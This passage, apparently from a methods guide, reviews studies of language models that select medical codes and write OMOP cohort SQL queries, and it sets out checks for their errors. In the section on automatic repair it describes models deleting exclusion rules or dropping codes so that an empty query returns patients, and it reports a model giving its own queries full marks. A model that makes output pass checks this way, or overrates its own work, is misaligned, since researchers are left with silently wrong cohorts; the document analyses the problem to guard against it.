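For an OMOP database, the limit on nearby codes is an avoidable weakness. Ryan's type 2 diabetes set expanded to 362 standard codes, so a cap of 60 additions could leave out many of them if similar code sets had not already supplied them. OMOP's ancestor table can provide every descendant of a code at once, but codes in other parts of the hierarchy still need a separate search.

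Having a model select codes from search results almost eliminates invented codes but can lead to extra ones. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on this task with primary-care codes. Most invented almost no codes, but they seldom declined to choose one, and some chose a code even for unintelligible text. A selector therefore needs an explicit option to reject every candidate, and a person still needs to review its choices.

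One way around the ceiling is to skip retrieval and have a model assess the whole vocabulary. Ochs, Sandu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large-Language Models for Medical Code List Creation*, had OpenAI's o3-mini score all 16,287 codes in the international version of ICD-10 for each of 17 conditions. When they kept every code the model had not scored as completely irrelevant, they lost only one reference code across all the conditions, but only 6.1% of the codes they kept were correct, or about 70 of roughly 1,100 per condition. The method is useful as a first filter, at least for a vocabulary of this size. The conditions come from a widely used index with published code lists, so they may have been easier for the model than most.

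A language model can also run its own searches. *Agentic Authoring of OMOP Concept Sets from Natural Language* describes an agent with tools for exploring medical vocabularies. These purpose-built tools worked better than unrestricted SQL access to the database. The agent ranked codes for each concept, and the share of reference codes in its top 100 was 0.965 on the development set and 0.835 on an independent set from studies of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The independent figure is the better guide to new work, although its reference was a "silver standard", which is less certain than a full expert review.

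GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these code-set studies, and stronger models have since replaced it. Zhang and colleagues' study, which appeared in September 2026, used the older GPT-4o. In October, *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms* (Ye, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on complete type 2 diabetes queries. Recall was as low as 0.01 when the systems had little information about the database and above 0.90 when they had detailed codebooks. Current models probably recall and select codes better than the RASC scores suggest, but they will still miss any code that the search fails to find.

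### When the selection question changes the meaning

Selecting codes requires a rule for which ones belong, and a reasonable-sounding rule can change the definition. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of using Large Language Models*, Swerdel, Dymshyts and colleagues compared code sets from GPT-4o with sets that researchers had built for 15 conditions. For each condition, they gathered a starting SNOMED code, its descendants and related codes suggested by PHOEBE, an OHDSI tool. GPT-4o then estimated what share of patients with each code would also have the condition. Swerdel and colleagues kept the codes with estimates of 95% or more, added their descendants and ran the same test again.

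In ten of the 15 conditions, most codes appeared in both the human set and the model's set. In the other five, the codes that only the model chose outnumbered the shared ones. The two sets agreed better on patients than on codes. When Swerdel and colleagues applied both sets to a large American claims database, most patients belonged to both cohorts in 13 of the 15 conditions.

The disagreements show how the 95% rule can add codes for a different symptom. GPT-4o put vomiting codes in the nausea set on the grounds that at least 95% of people who vomit also feel nauseous. That may be true, and a researcher who wants to find everyone with nausea might accept the extra codes, but one who is comparing nausea and vomiting as separate side effects of a drug would not.

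For plaque psoriasis, the rule had the opposite effect. The researchers included the general code for psoriasis, but GPT-4o left it out because it estimated that fewer than 95% of people with that code have the plaque form. The estimate is probably right, but clinicians often record just "psoriasis", so without that code the model's set missed most of the patients in the researchers' cohort.

In both cases the model was asked whether a code *predicts* the condition, and it answered that question, but the researcher may have wanted to know whether the code *means* the condition. A threshold of 95% also favours PPV over sensitivity, since it rejects a code that would add nine true cases for every false one. Only some studies need that strictness, so the choice belongs in the intent statement and shouldn't be left to a prompt.

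The human sets had errors too. For obesity, Swerdel and colleagues thought the researchers had wrongly included "Localized adiposity" and "Fat pad syndrome", while GPT-4o had wrongly included "Increased body mass index" and missed "Childhood obesity". For angina, the model added many heart attack codes, and the researchers included "Chest pain", which brought in many patients. Swerdel and colleagues considered this code too unspecific because fewer than 95% of people with it have angina. The 95% threshold is the model's own rule, so this isn't an independent judgement of the human set, but few clinicians would treat every chest pain as angina.

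The wording of the question can matter more than the threshold. Anand, Ostropolets and colleagues, in *Utility of Large Language Models for Concept Set Curation*, asked two earlier models whether each PHOEBE recommendation was "specific" to a disease. The prompt explained that a condition is specific if anyone who has it definitely has the disease. For type 1 diabetes, GPT-3.5 accepted 95% of the correct codes and GPT-4o accepted none. GPT-4o's stated reason for rejecting "Type 1 diabetes mellitus uncontrolled" was that "uncontrolled" describes how well the disease is managed and adds no evidence about its type. The stronger model did worse with the same prompt, so researchers should retest a prompt whenever they change models.

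Swerdel (2026) has since revised the method in *Phenelope*, which describes a software package that still uses GPT-4o but explicitly accepts synonyms and subtypes, and lets the researcher specify the clinical context and any excluded conditions. The 95% rule remains one of several ways a code can enter the set. In the sample output for "Somnolence or Sedation", the model accepts narcolepsy because it involves excessive daytime sleepiness. This would be a mistake in a study of drugs that make people drowsy, because narcolepsy is a neurological disorder that the drug did not cause. A researcher who anticipated the mistake could prevent it by listing narcolepsy as an excluded condition.

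### Codes that experts miss

A model can also help to find codes that are missing from an expert's set. In *Phecoder*, Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues (2026) ranked 67,632 ICD codes by how closely their descriptions matched the name of a condition. They used embedding models, which can match by meaning even when a code and a condition share no words. They compared the top 100 codes with PhecodeX, a widely used collection of expert code sets, for 1,125 conditions with more than ten codes each. The best single model found a median of 86% of the expert codes, and a combination of models found 89%.

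The more interesting codes were the highly ranked ones that PhecodeX lacked. Bennett and colleagues had a specialist, who did not know which codes came from PhecodeX, review the results for six psychiatric conditions. The specialist found that each of the six expert sets lacked relevant codes. The set for opioid use disorders lacked 17, about 15% of the relevant codes that the system had retrieved. None would have been easy to find by browsing the related parts of the hierarchy.

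One of those codes was "Heroin causing adverse effects in therapeutic use". It's debatable whether a bad reaction to a drug given as treatment indicates a use disorder, and only one specialist reviewed the codes. The effect on patient numbers also depends on which of the specialist's ratings one counts. Bennett and colleagues report that the expanded sets roughly doubled the number of potential patients, but those sets include codes that the specialist rated only "possibly relevant". With clearly relevant codes alone, the typical cohort hardly grew, so a long list of missing codes can make little difference to a study. Schizophrenia was an exception, with 1.7 to 2.4 times as many patients.

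Expert code sets may have gaps, which makes it hard to build a good reference standard. In October 2025, OHDSI (2025) ran an experiment that compared four AI methods with teams of researchers who had 30 minutes to build each code set. The organisers accepted every code that all the sets shared, and clinical experts decided on the rest. This is fairer than scoring a model against a single expert's list, but the reference could not include a code that every team and AI method missed, so the omission would not lower their recall scores.

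### A code set for the running example

OHDSI's *Mind Meets Machines*, the set of instructions for the same experiment, provides useful models for writing down the scope of each set. The scope for systemic lupus lists synonyms, related diseases that don't qualify, and whether a past diagnosis counts. It also excludes lupus vulgaris, a form of tuberculosis that shares the word "lupus" but is a different disease. For the metformin study, the main scopes might look like this:

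| Code set | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes with or without complications | Type 1, gestational diabetes, diabetes caused by a drug or another disease, prediabetes, family history |
| Unspecified diabetes | Diabetes codes that do not state a type | Any code that states a type |
| Type 1 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes with or without complications | Complications that do not state a type |
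| Metformin alone | Every strength and form with metformin as the only ingredient | Combination pills |
| All diabetes drugs | Insulin and every other drug for lowering blood sugar, including metformin and combination pills | Test strips and other supplies |

Unspecified diabetes has its own set because the intent statement leaves its role undecided.

Adding all descendants works for one of the two drug sets but not the other. In OMOP, the descendants of metformin include combination pills that contain it. These pills belong in the set of all diabetes drugs, which the query uses to find earlier treatment, but not in the metformin set, which determines the index date. If the model included them in both sets, people starting a combination pill would enter the study.

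The following procedure draws on the evidence above, although none of the studies tested it as a whole:

1. **Collect candidates from the vocabulary.** For type 2 diabetes, start with OMOP code 201826 and all its descendants. Search code names for older terms such as "type II", "non-insulin-dependent" and "adult-onset", and add the codes from published diabetes sets. The model can suggest more terms to search for, but it should not supply codes from memory.
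2. **Sort every candidate against the written scope.** The model marks each one "include", "leave out" or "unsure", with a short reason, and identifies it by its number in the list. The prompt should ask whether the code meets the scope. It should ask what share of patients have the disease only if the researcher wants that rule. A program then checks that no candidate has gone unanswered.
3. **Look up the selected codes.** The program confirms that each identifier exists, is still valid and belongs to the right vocabulary, and attaches the official name. This catches a SNOMED code in place of an OMOP identifier.
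4. **Read the results, starting with the most common codes.** The researcher or a clinician reads the included and unsure codes, then the rejected codes that patients have most often. In the psoriasis example, this would have put the decisive omission near the top of the list. The reviewer should also see which source codes map to each standard code, since that was how type 1 diabetes got into Ryan's type 2 set.
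5. **Search again by a different route.** If the first search used the hierarchy and keywords, the second could rank codes by meaning, as Phecoder does. If it finds codes that belong, the first search was too narrow and needs widening. If it finds none, that is some reassurance, but both searches may share a blind spot, and only patient records might reveal it.
6. **Save the decisions with the set.** The record should include the vocabulary version, the parent codes, whether each one brings in its descendants, and the reasons for rejecting close calls. An entry for a parent code with descendants can change when the vocabulary does, so the researcher should also save the full list of codes that the study actually used.

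## Generating the full cohort definition: dates, thresholds and combined criteria

Once the code sets are right, the query still has to combine them, count records, apply thresholds and put events in order. If a model translates each criterion correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get every part of a cohort definition with ten criteria right only 60% of the time. Researchers usually test whether a generated query runs or whether experts approve of it, and rarely compare the patients it selects with the patients it should have selected.

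### Four criteria at one hospital

*Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* (2025) made that comparison at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, whose OMOP database covers almost five million patients. The system used GPT-4 to turn clinical trial eligibility criteria into SQL. It split the text into separate criteria, dropped those that could not be checked in a database, such as informed consent, and simplified the rest. GPT-4 then matched each clinical term to an OMOP code and wrote the query.

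The researchers took their reference code sets from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, an American project that pools health records. The three trials in this test had 40 criteria between them, but only four had a usable reference set. For each of the four, the researchers compared the patients from the generated query with those from the reference, using two measures:

Jaccard index = patients in both groups ÷ patients in either group

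Overlap coefficient = patients in both groups ÷ patients in the smaller group

Ostropolets and colleagues used the Jaccard index for their nine teams. This index falls both when a query misses patients and when it adds extra ones. The overlap coefficient, by contrast, is 1.0 whenever one group lies entirely inside the other, however much they differ in size.

Type 2 diabetes had a Jaccard index of 0.03 and an overlap coefficient of 1.0. Suppose the reference selects 10,000 patients and the generated query returns 300 of them and nobody else. The Jaccard index is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03, and the overlap coefficient is 300 ÷ 300, or 1.0. The query has missed 97% of the reference patients, but a clinician who reviewed the charts of the 300 it returned would find nothing wrong. According to the study, the query probably left out descendants, like the parent-only query in the metformin example.

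| Criterion | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient | What the scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.81 | 1.0 | One group lies inside the other and is 81% of its size |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.03 | 1.0 | The query found about 3% of the reference patients and no others |
| Uncontrolled hypertension | 0.18 | 0.48 | The groups share about half of the smaller one, and the larger is roughly twice its size |
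| Pregnancy | 0 | 0 | The groups have no patients in common |

The hypertension scores don't show whether the generated group was larger or smaller than the reference group. If it was smaller, about half of its patients were correct and it included only about a fifth of the reference patients. If it was larger, those two proportions are reversed. The zeros for pregnancy are also ambiguous. An empty result would be a visible failure in a hospital of this size, but a query that returned a thousand wrong patients would also score zero.

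This evidence is limited because the study tested only four single criteria, none involving a sequence of events, on a model from March 2024. The figures in the results table are safer to use than those in the discussion, which differ slightly and include a zero for a haemoglobin query that the table does not list.

Thresholds may be harder to get right than these four criteria suggest, because the query must also apply each one to the correct laboratory test. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 chose the right OMOP code for 16 of 22 drug terms but only 31 of 81 measurement terms.

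### Errors that stop a query and errors that don't

The same researchers ran a larger experiment with eight models, five prompts and 19 trials, which made 760 attempts. An automatic checker found what the study calls hallucinations in 249 of them (32.7%). The study sorts 235 into five classes:

| Class | Number | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Real code in the wrong domain, such as a drug code in the diagnosis table | 80 | The query runs, and the code matches nothing |
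| Placeholder in place of a code | 67 | A text placeholder usually stops the query, but a number does not |
| Wrong table, column or syntax | 63 | The database rejects the query |
| Code that does not exist | 20 | The query runs, and the code matches nothing |
| Words in a field that needs a code | 5 | The database usually rejects the query |

By this sorting, about 100 of the 235 errors would let the query run, and so would some of the placeholders. A model that writes 0 as a placeholder produces valid SQL, and OMOP uses 0 to mark records that have no standard code, so the query could even return patients.

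A code that matches nothing is easier to notice in some parts of a query than in others. If it is the only code for an inclusion criterion, the result is empty. If it is one of twenty codes, the loss is easy to miss. If it defines an exclusion, the query excludes nobody and returns an ordinary number of patients. For example, a metformin query that used such a code to exclude type 1 diabetes would keep everyone with type 1 diabetes who met the other criteria.

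None of the five classes covers valid codes with missing descendants or valid codes used in the wrong logic. The type 2 diabetes query that missed 97% of its patients could therefore have counted as free of hallucinations.

The study's headline comparison is also unreliable because the reported rates don't match its stated formula. It reports "effective SQL" rates of 75.8% for llama3:8b, a small open model, and 45.3% for GPT-4, and concludes that the small model did far better. The formula multiplies the share of attempts that produced SQL by the share without hallucinations, which gives 69.7% for llama3:8b (88.4% × 78.9%) and 64.9% for GPT-4 (97.9% × 66.3%). Under the formula, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, and GPT-3.5 ranks first with 70.6%.

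### How the model rated its own queries

Two experts and the model separately rated the queries for seven trials on a scale from 1 (noncompliant) to 4 (fully compliant).

| What they rated | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| SQL syntax | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Use of OMOP tables and fields | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| Match with the trial's criteria | 3.19 | 3.53 |
| Inclusion of the right concepts | 3.43 | 3.54 |
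| Correctness of code identifiers | 3.79 | 4.00 |

The largest gap was in how well the query matched the criteria, and it was widest for criteria with time relationships or several conditions, where silent errors are most likely. The model's ratings were somewhat informative, since it also gave this dimension its lowest average. But it gave every query full marks for code identifiers, so those ratings could not have helped anyone find the queries with wrong codes.

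### Thirty queries that ran

Older models had a similar weakness with combined criteria. *Large language models facilitate the generation of electronic health record phenotyping algorithms* (Yan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Bard in October 2023. The two GPT models scored best and found relevant clinical concepts, but they often combined them badly. Some of the resulting definitions missed many true cases, and others included many people without the disease.

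A newer study by some of the same researchers used stronger models and real documentation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 the documents for five published phenotype definitions. Each model received each document in three forms: complete, text and tables only, and diagrams only. All 30 resulting queries ran after minor fixes, but two experts found seven kinds of error in them.

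1. **Wrong logic**, such as accepting one diagnosis where the document requires several.
2. **Incomplete code sets**, such as missing drugs or laboratory tests.
3. **Misuse of the database**, such as searching for words in place of codes.
4. **Wrong thresholds or parameters**, such as "at least" for "more than".
5. **Invented conditions** that the document does not contain.
6. **Oversimplified rules**, such as several required steps merged into one broad "or".
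7. **Misread documents**, such as exclusions that appear only in a diagram and never reach the query.

"Minor fixes" may understate the work needed, since one query used placeholder table names and the experts described it as not executable without substantial further work. Before the experts saw the queries, each model had written out the algorithm in steps and compared it with the document, then written the SQL and reviewed it. The errors the experts found remained after both checks.

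#### One diagnosis or several

The document for autoimmune disease requires repeated diagnoses over time. The query from o3 accepted one diagnosis or one laboratory result. The difference in SQL is small. A query for repeated diagnoses needs an extra step that groups records by patient and counts the dates:

`GROUP BY person_id HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT condition_start_date) >= 2`

Suppose 1,000 people have at least one code for lupus, and 600 of them have codes on two or more dates. The repeated-diagnosis rule selects those 600, the single-diagnosis rule selects all 1,000, and neither number looks wrong. The additional 400 would include people whose doctors later ruled lupus out, along with some who have lupus but visited only once.

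Even a query that counts to two can be wrong. With `COUNT(*) >= 2`, two records from the same visit would be enough.

#### "At least" or "more than"

The document for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, defines one stage by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The patient's creatinine must rise to more than 3 times its baseline, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote "at least 3 times". For a patient with a baseline of 1.0 mg/dL, a reading of exactly 3.0 qualifies only under the model's version.

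This probably affects few patients, so nobody would notice it from the total, but the cause may matter more. The widely used KDIGO guideline includes patients at exactly 3 times baseline, so the model may have replaced the document's rule with the KDIGO rule from its training data. Researchers who deliberately depart from a standard definition should check those departures first.

Opus also added a requirement that creatinine be below 30, which was not in the document. In mg/dL, this would remove only impossible readings, much like Ryan's upper limit for HbA1c. But many hospitals report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and healthy adults usually have values well above 30 in that unit, so the same requirement would remove nearly everyone there.

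#### Dates and combinations

In a definition of major heart events, Opus counted the days between two events without regard to which came first. The same approach would break the metformin statement's rule that the first dispensing must come no more than 90 days after diagnosis. If the query checks only that the two dates are within 90 days of each other, a person who started metformin 80 days *before* the first diagnosis code also qualifies.

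For type 2 diabetes, o3 merged several required pathways into broad "or" conditions. For example, a definition might require a diagnosis plus either a diabetes drug or a high HbA1c. A query that accepts any one of the three uses the same code sets and thresholds, but it also admits people who take metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome and have never had diabetes.

#### Which documents worked best

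Queries generated from diagrams alone were much worse than the others. Those generated from text and tables were almost as good as those from the complete document. Both models scored highest on autoimmune disease, where the document gives the logic in pseudo-code. Yan and colleagues conclude that clearer documentation would improve queries more than better models would.

That is plausible, but only one of the five definitions had such explicit pseudo-code, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the disease. The text-only version, which omitted the pseudo-code, did only slightly worse. Good documentation also did not prevent the single-diagnosis error, which o3 made even when given the complete autoimmune document.

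The experts scored the SQL without comparing the selected patients with a reference cohort. The study shows what kinds of error remain in queries that run, but not how many patients each error affects.

### Error kinds by visibility

Taken together, the Asan and Yan studies suggest the following division. The last column gives the simplest way to expose each error.

| Error | Visible when the query runs? | What would expose it |
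|---|---|---|
| Misspelled column or missing table | Yes | The database's own error message |
| Words or a text placeholder in a code field | Usually | The database's own error message |
| Nonexistent code, or a code in the wrong domain | Only if it empties the result | Looking up each code and its domain |
| Missing descendants or other codes | Rarely | Comparing the code set with its written scope |
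| One diagnosis accepted where several are required | No | Testing a patient with one diagnosis |
| Wrong threshold, operator or unit | Only if the effect is extreme | Testing values at the limit, in each unit |
| Window that runs in the wrong direction | No | Testing a patient whose events are in reverse order |
| "And" replaced by "or" | No, unless the cohort becomes implausibly large | Testing a patient who meets only one condition |
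| Missing exclusion | No | Matching each line of the intent statement to the query |
| Invented condition | Only if it removes nearly everyone | Matching each line of the query to the intent statement |

The last two rows need different checks. A reviewer who looks for every written criterion in the query will find the omissions but may overlook a condition that the model added. Finding added conditions requires comparing each condition in the query with the written criteria.

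### Plausible answers from the wrong cohort

*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CLINSQL, a benchmark of 633 questions about hospital patients. A typical question asks for the 30-day readmission rate among women of a given age who were transferred from another hospital with a heart attack. Each query gets an SQL score for whether it contains the right cohort logic, and an execution score for whether its results have the right format and fall within accepted ranges. GPT-5 graded both against expert-written checklists.

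GPT-5-mini had the highest execution score, at 74.7%, but its SQL score was only 42.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7% on execution and 47.3% on SQL, and GPT-5 scored 68.4% and 45.9%. These scores average partial credit, so 74.7% is not the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered correctly. The SQL score is also strict, because failing one critical requirement removes all credit for that branch of the checklist.

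Shen and colleagues examined 40 cases where the query and result scores differed by at least 20 points to see why. In about 95% of them, the results scored well and the query scored badly, typically because the query lacked an exclusion, part of the time logic or the right unit of counting. The final numbers were still close to the reference, which can easily happen with averages because adding a few hundred ineligible patients may barely change the mean length of stay. The error may not harm someone who wants only that mean, but anyone who uses the same query to select patients for a study will include ineligible patients.

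In a sample of 60 GPT-5-mini cases, 54% of the errors were in cohort specification and coding. The model often replaced explicit codes with keyword searches or loosened the links between tables, which made the cohort too broad. Another 24% were output format problems, many of them visible, and 14% were errors in the statistics.

Even with the correct diagnosis codes, GPT-5-mini missed much of the required logic. In a further test, the prompt included the ICD codes from the reference query and the expected column names. On medium-difficulty questions, the model's execution score rose from 75.6% to 85.9%, but its SQL score rose only from 36.4% to 41.1%.

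Ambiguous questions don't seem to explain these scores. When a second annotator wrote new queries for 50 of the questions, 46 returned the same results as the reference and only one selected a clinically different group. The nine teams in Ostropolets and colleagues' study agreed far less, but they had to reconstruct a whole published cohort from a written description.

### Writing the logic before the codes

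Separating the logic from the codes can reduce the load on the model. *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2025) describes a system in use at the drug company Bayer. The model first writes a query with named placeholders, such as `condition@hypertension`, and a second step replaces each placeholder with codes. For the metformin study, the placeholders could point to code sets the researcher has already reviewed.

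The system also shows the model similar questions and cohort definitions with their SQL. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi ran the generated queries on a large American claims database and compared the patients they returned with those from reference queries. They report F1, here calculated from patients instead of codes. A query that failed or returned no patients scored zero, so dividing the average F1 by the share of queries that returned patients gives the average for those queries alone.

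| Model | Returned patients | Average F1, all queries | Average F1, queries that returned patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 78.1% | 57.8% | about 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 93.3% | 72.8% | about 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | 55.2% | 42.4% | about 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with examples | 91.3% | 75.4% | about 83% |

The examples raised Claude's overall score by 15 points, but by only about 4 among the queries that returned patients. Most of the improvement came from fewer visible failures. The 4-point gain may understate the benefit, since the queries that began to return patients were perhaps the harder ones. Still, a researcher has only slightly more reason to trust a cohort from the improved system than one from the basic system.

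The generated queries matched the reference queries more closely on index dates than on which patients to include. Excluding failed queries, Claude's index dates were within 30 days of the reference dates about 97% of the time among patients whom both queries selected. The reference queries began as model output that people then reviewed and corrected, so they may share some of the mistakes that models tend to make.

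CohortFlow goes further by having the model fill in only a structured specification, which an ordinary program turns into SQL. Chen and colleagues tested the program on 13 hand-written specifications, and all 13 resulting queries executed. A small model with 8 billion parameters reached the 77.0% score on individual requirements when it had to produce the specifications from natural language. These are separate steps, so if the model misunderstands a requirement, even a reliable program will translate the mistake into a query that runs.

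Correct requirements also have to be combined correctly. Where the individual requirements were complete enough to score, CohortFlow combined them with the right "and" and "or" logic in 85.7% of cases and got the time relations right in 90.5%. It asked for clarification after only one of eight deliberately ambiguous corrections. Chen and colleagues warn that successful execution is not evidence that a cohort is clinically correct. Larger models would probably do better on all of these measures.

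### How automatic repair hides errors

Many systems run the query, send any error message back to the model and ask for a new version. This works well for visible failures. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, tested such a loop on a database of Chicago crimes. The system had the database check each query before running it and gave the model up to two more attempts if the check failed. The loop repaired all 160 failures, so every query that reached the database ran, but some still returned the wrong answer.

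CLINSQL shows the same limit on clinical data. On laboratory questions, only 41.0% of GPT-5-mini's first queries ran. After up to two repairs, 92.3% ran, but the SQL score for those questions was 40.7%, so repaired queries often had the wrong logic. Shen and colleagues do not give a score from before the repairs, so it is unclear whether repair introduced new errors. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash. Repair removed nearly all execution errors apart from timeouts, but did not correct queries that ran with the wrong meaning.

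An error message about a misspelled column identifies a mistake that can be fixed without changing the cohort. An empty result is riskier because it doesn't show why nothing matched. According to *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the existing systems RSL-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL regenerate a query until it returns something or they reach a limit on attempts.

The metformin study shows how this can go wrong. Its intent statement excludes anyone who received a diabetes drug in the 365 days *before* the index date. Suppose the model ends that window with `drug_date <= index_date`, where it should have written `drug_date < index_date`. Everyone in the cohort receives metformin on the index date, so the query excludes them all. When the loop reports an empty result, the model could respond in several ways:

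- It could change `<=` to `<`, which is the correct repair.
- It could take metformin off the list of earlier drugs, which admits people who were already taking it.
- It could delete the washout rule, which admits people who were already taking any diabetes drug.

Each version returns patients, so the loop stops at whichever one the model tries first. The last two turn a visible failure into a silent misspecification. Ryan found patients who had started metformin before their first recorded diagnosis, and either of these two repairs could wrongly count many of them as new users.

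A safer loop would repair only queries that the database rejects. It would pass an empty result to the researcher, with the number of patients remaining after each criterion. In this case the count would fall to zero at the washout rule, so the researcher could see where the mistake was. The system should also save the query before each repair. If a repair changes a code set, threshold, date window or exclusion, the researcher should approve it, just as they would a change to the intent statement. None of these studies tested such limits.

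### Wrong out of how many?

Repair also makes error rates hard to compare, because studies divide by different totals. Suppose 20 of 100 queries fail at first and repair makes all 20 run, 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and is right | 60 | 72 |
| Runs and is wrong | 20 | 28 |
| Fails visibly | 20 | 0 |
| Share of all queries without a right answer | 40% | 28% |
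| Share of running queries that are wrong | 25% | 28% |

Twelve more queries give the right answer, which a developer would see as an improvement, but the risk has risen slightly for a researcher who sees only the returned results. The share of wrong queries among those that run is more useful for deciding whether to trust a cohort.

That figure can make a weak system look better than it is, however, because excluding the queries that fail to run often excludes the hardest questions. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o on databases of increasing complexity, including a healthcare database. On the most complex databases, 57.2% of the queries that ran matched the reference when GPT-4o had help finding the relevant tables, compared with 77.8% when it did not. GPT-4o appeared to do better without help because fewer of its queries ran at all.

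| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The Asan study, 760 attempts | 32.7% had a hallucination | Share of all attempts with a detected fault, visible or silent |
| Yan and colleagues | 30 of 30 ran after fixes | Kinds of error in running queries, with no overall error rate |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini scored 42.7% for SQL | Average partial credit, not a share of correct queries |
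| Ziletti and D'Ambrosi | Claude's average F1 was 72.8% | Agreement on patients across all queries; about 78% among those that returned patients |
| Lee and colleagues' physician study | 28% of judged answers were wrong | Errors among the answers that users received |
| Rao and colleagues | 87.5% of answers were correct | Share of all questions; about 95% among queries that ran |
| Mishra and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched 68.7–87.4% of references | Share of running queries only |

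The two figures for Rao and colleagues differ because a separate filter wrongly rejected 8 of the 96 questions. About 84 of the 88 queries that ran were right.

No clinical study in the table reports how many complete cohort definitions selected the right patients. Lee and colleagues come closest, but their users also asked for simple counts and facts. Their study used GPT-5.4, and the newest models in CLINSQL date from 2025. Current models are stronger, so their error rates are probably lower than the ones reported here.

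### Errors in the answer keys

The general studies give a rough range. About 5% of the queries that ran on the small Chicago database were wrong, and 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's queries that ran on the most complex business databases did not match the reference. Filters determine who enters a cohort, and wrong filters seem to be the most common fault. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) attributes 129 of 288 errors of meaning to wrong filters, compared with 44 to wrong joins between tables.

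Some of these disagreements come from errors in the benchmark. The same study estimates that 17.5% of its 508 questions have a defective reference query. Wang and colleagues corrected 412 entries in the development set of BIRD, a widely used benchmark. *DRL* (2026) manually checked 50 GPT-4o queries that ran but did not match the reference, and found that 10 were not reasoning errors by the model. If the same proportion applied to Sonnet's 31%, the rate of reasoning errors would be about 25%. Benchmarks can also miss errors, since a wrong query may happen to return the right result on a small test database.

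One CLINSQL question asks for the lowest sodium level on admission among men with heart failure. The reference query discards every reading below 120 or above 160, presumably to remove data errors, and returns 120.0, the lowest value the filter allows. Sodium can fall below 120 in severe heart failure, so the filter can exclude the patients the question is about. A model that kept their readings could give a better answer than the reference and still lose marks for it.

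## Checking the query before it runs on real data

A reviewer can find many of these errors without using real patient records. Having a program look up the query's codes takes seconds. Reading the full list of codes takes longer, and comparing the logic with the intent statement takes longer still. Testing the query on invented patients takes the most work, but it is the only one of these checks that shows what the query actually does.

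### Looking up the codes in the finished query

The codes in the finished query need to be looked up even if the researcher checked every code while building the code sets, because the model can drop, add or mistype codes when it writes the SQL. A program extracts each code and checks in OMOP's vocabulary table that it exists, is still valid and is a standard code. The code's domain (OMOP's label for a kind of record, such as a condition or a drug) should also match the table that the query searches.

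In the Asan study, this lookup would have caught the nonexistent codes and those in the wrong domain, which together made up 100 of the 235 classified errors. It would also catch a 0 that a model wrote as a placeholder. A program that tested only whether a code exists would accept 0, because OMOP's vocabulary has an entry for it named "No matching concept". The lookup would reject it because the entry is not a standard code and does not belong to a clinical domain.

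The parent-only query passes every part of this check, because 201826 is a valid code in the right table.

Simple text rules can test a small part of a query's logic with very little computation. The system in *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) looks for certain words in a question and checks the SQL for a matching feature. The word "unique", for example, requires `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`. Tian and Zhang kept the rules few and precise because a false alarm can lead the model to change a correct query. With these rules and a step that samples the database's contents, GPT-4o's accuracy on the BIRD benchmark rose from 52.2% to 65.1%. In their summary of the rules, however, any comparison operator satisfies "at least", so the check could accept `>` where the question needs `>=`.

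For a cohort definition, searching for numbers may be more useful than searching for words. The metformin statement contains 365, 90 and 18. A program could flag any of these that are missing from the query, and any number in the query that is not in the statement. This check would have exposed the limit of 30 that Claude Opus 4.1 added to the creatinine rule. It would not show whether the query counts the 90 days forwards or backwards from diagnosis.

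### Reading the expanded list

OMOP's vocabulary tables contain no patients, so a reviewer can see which codes a query will match before running it on anyone's records. A program takes the code conditions from the SQL, applies them to the vocabulary and prints the matching names. The parent-only query would print one name, whereas Ryan's type 2 diabetes set produced 362. It would be just as easy to spot combination pills in a metformin list.

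The expanded list of codes has to come from the SQL itself. An approved code set may specify "include descendants" while the query omits the join to the ancestor table, and rereading the approved set will not reveal the omission. If the expanded list matches one that someone has already reviewed, nobody needs to read it again.

The list does not show how many diagnoses the query requires or the order in which events must happen, and a missing code is as easy to overlook here as in the original code set.

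### Translating the query back into words

A model can describe a query's logic in ordinary language so that the researcher can compare it with the intent statement. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, trace this idea to an early proposal for letting users confirm that a query captured what they meant. The model that writes the description should be given only the SQL, because if it is also given the intent statement, it may describe what the query was supposed to do rather than what it does.

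The researcher should compare the two texts in both directions to find rules the query added and rules it left out.

A loose translation can hide an error. Suppose the query contains this condition:

`ABS(DATEDIFF(day, diagnosis_date, metformin_date)) < 90`

"Metformin within 90 days of diagnosis" is a fair summary of the query and sounds just like the intent. A more exact translation, "metformin from 89 days before diagnosis to 89 days after it", shows that the window runs in both directions and omits day 90. The prompt should therefore include questions about which event comes first in each time window, whether the end days count, and what happens to a value exactly at a threshold.

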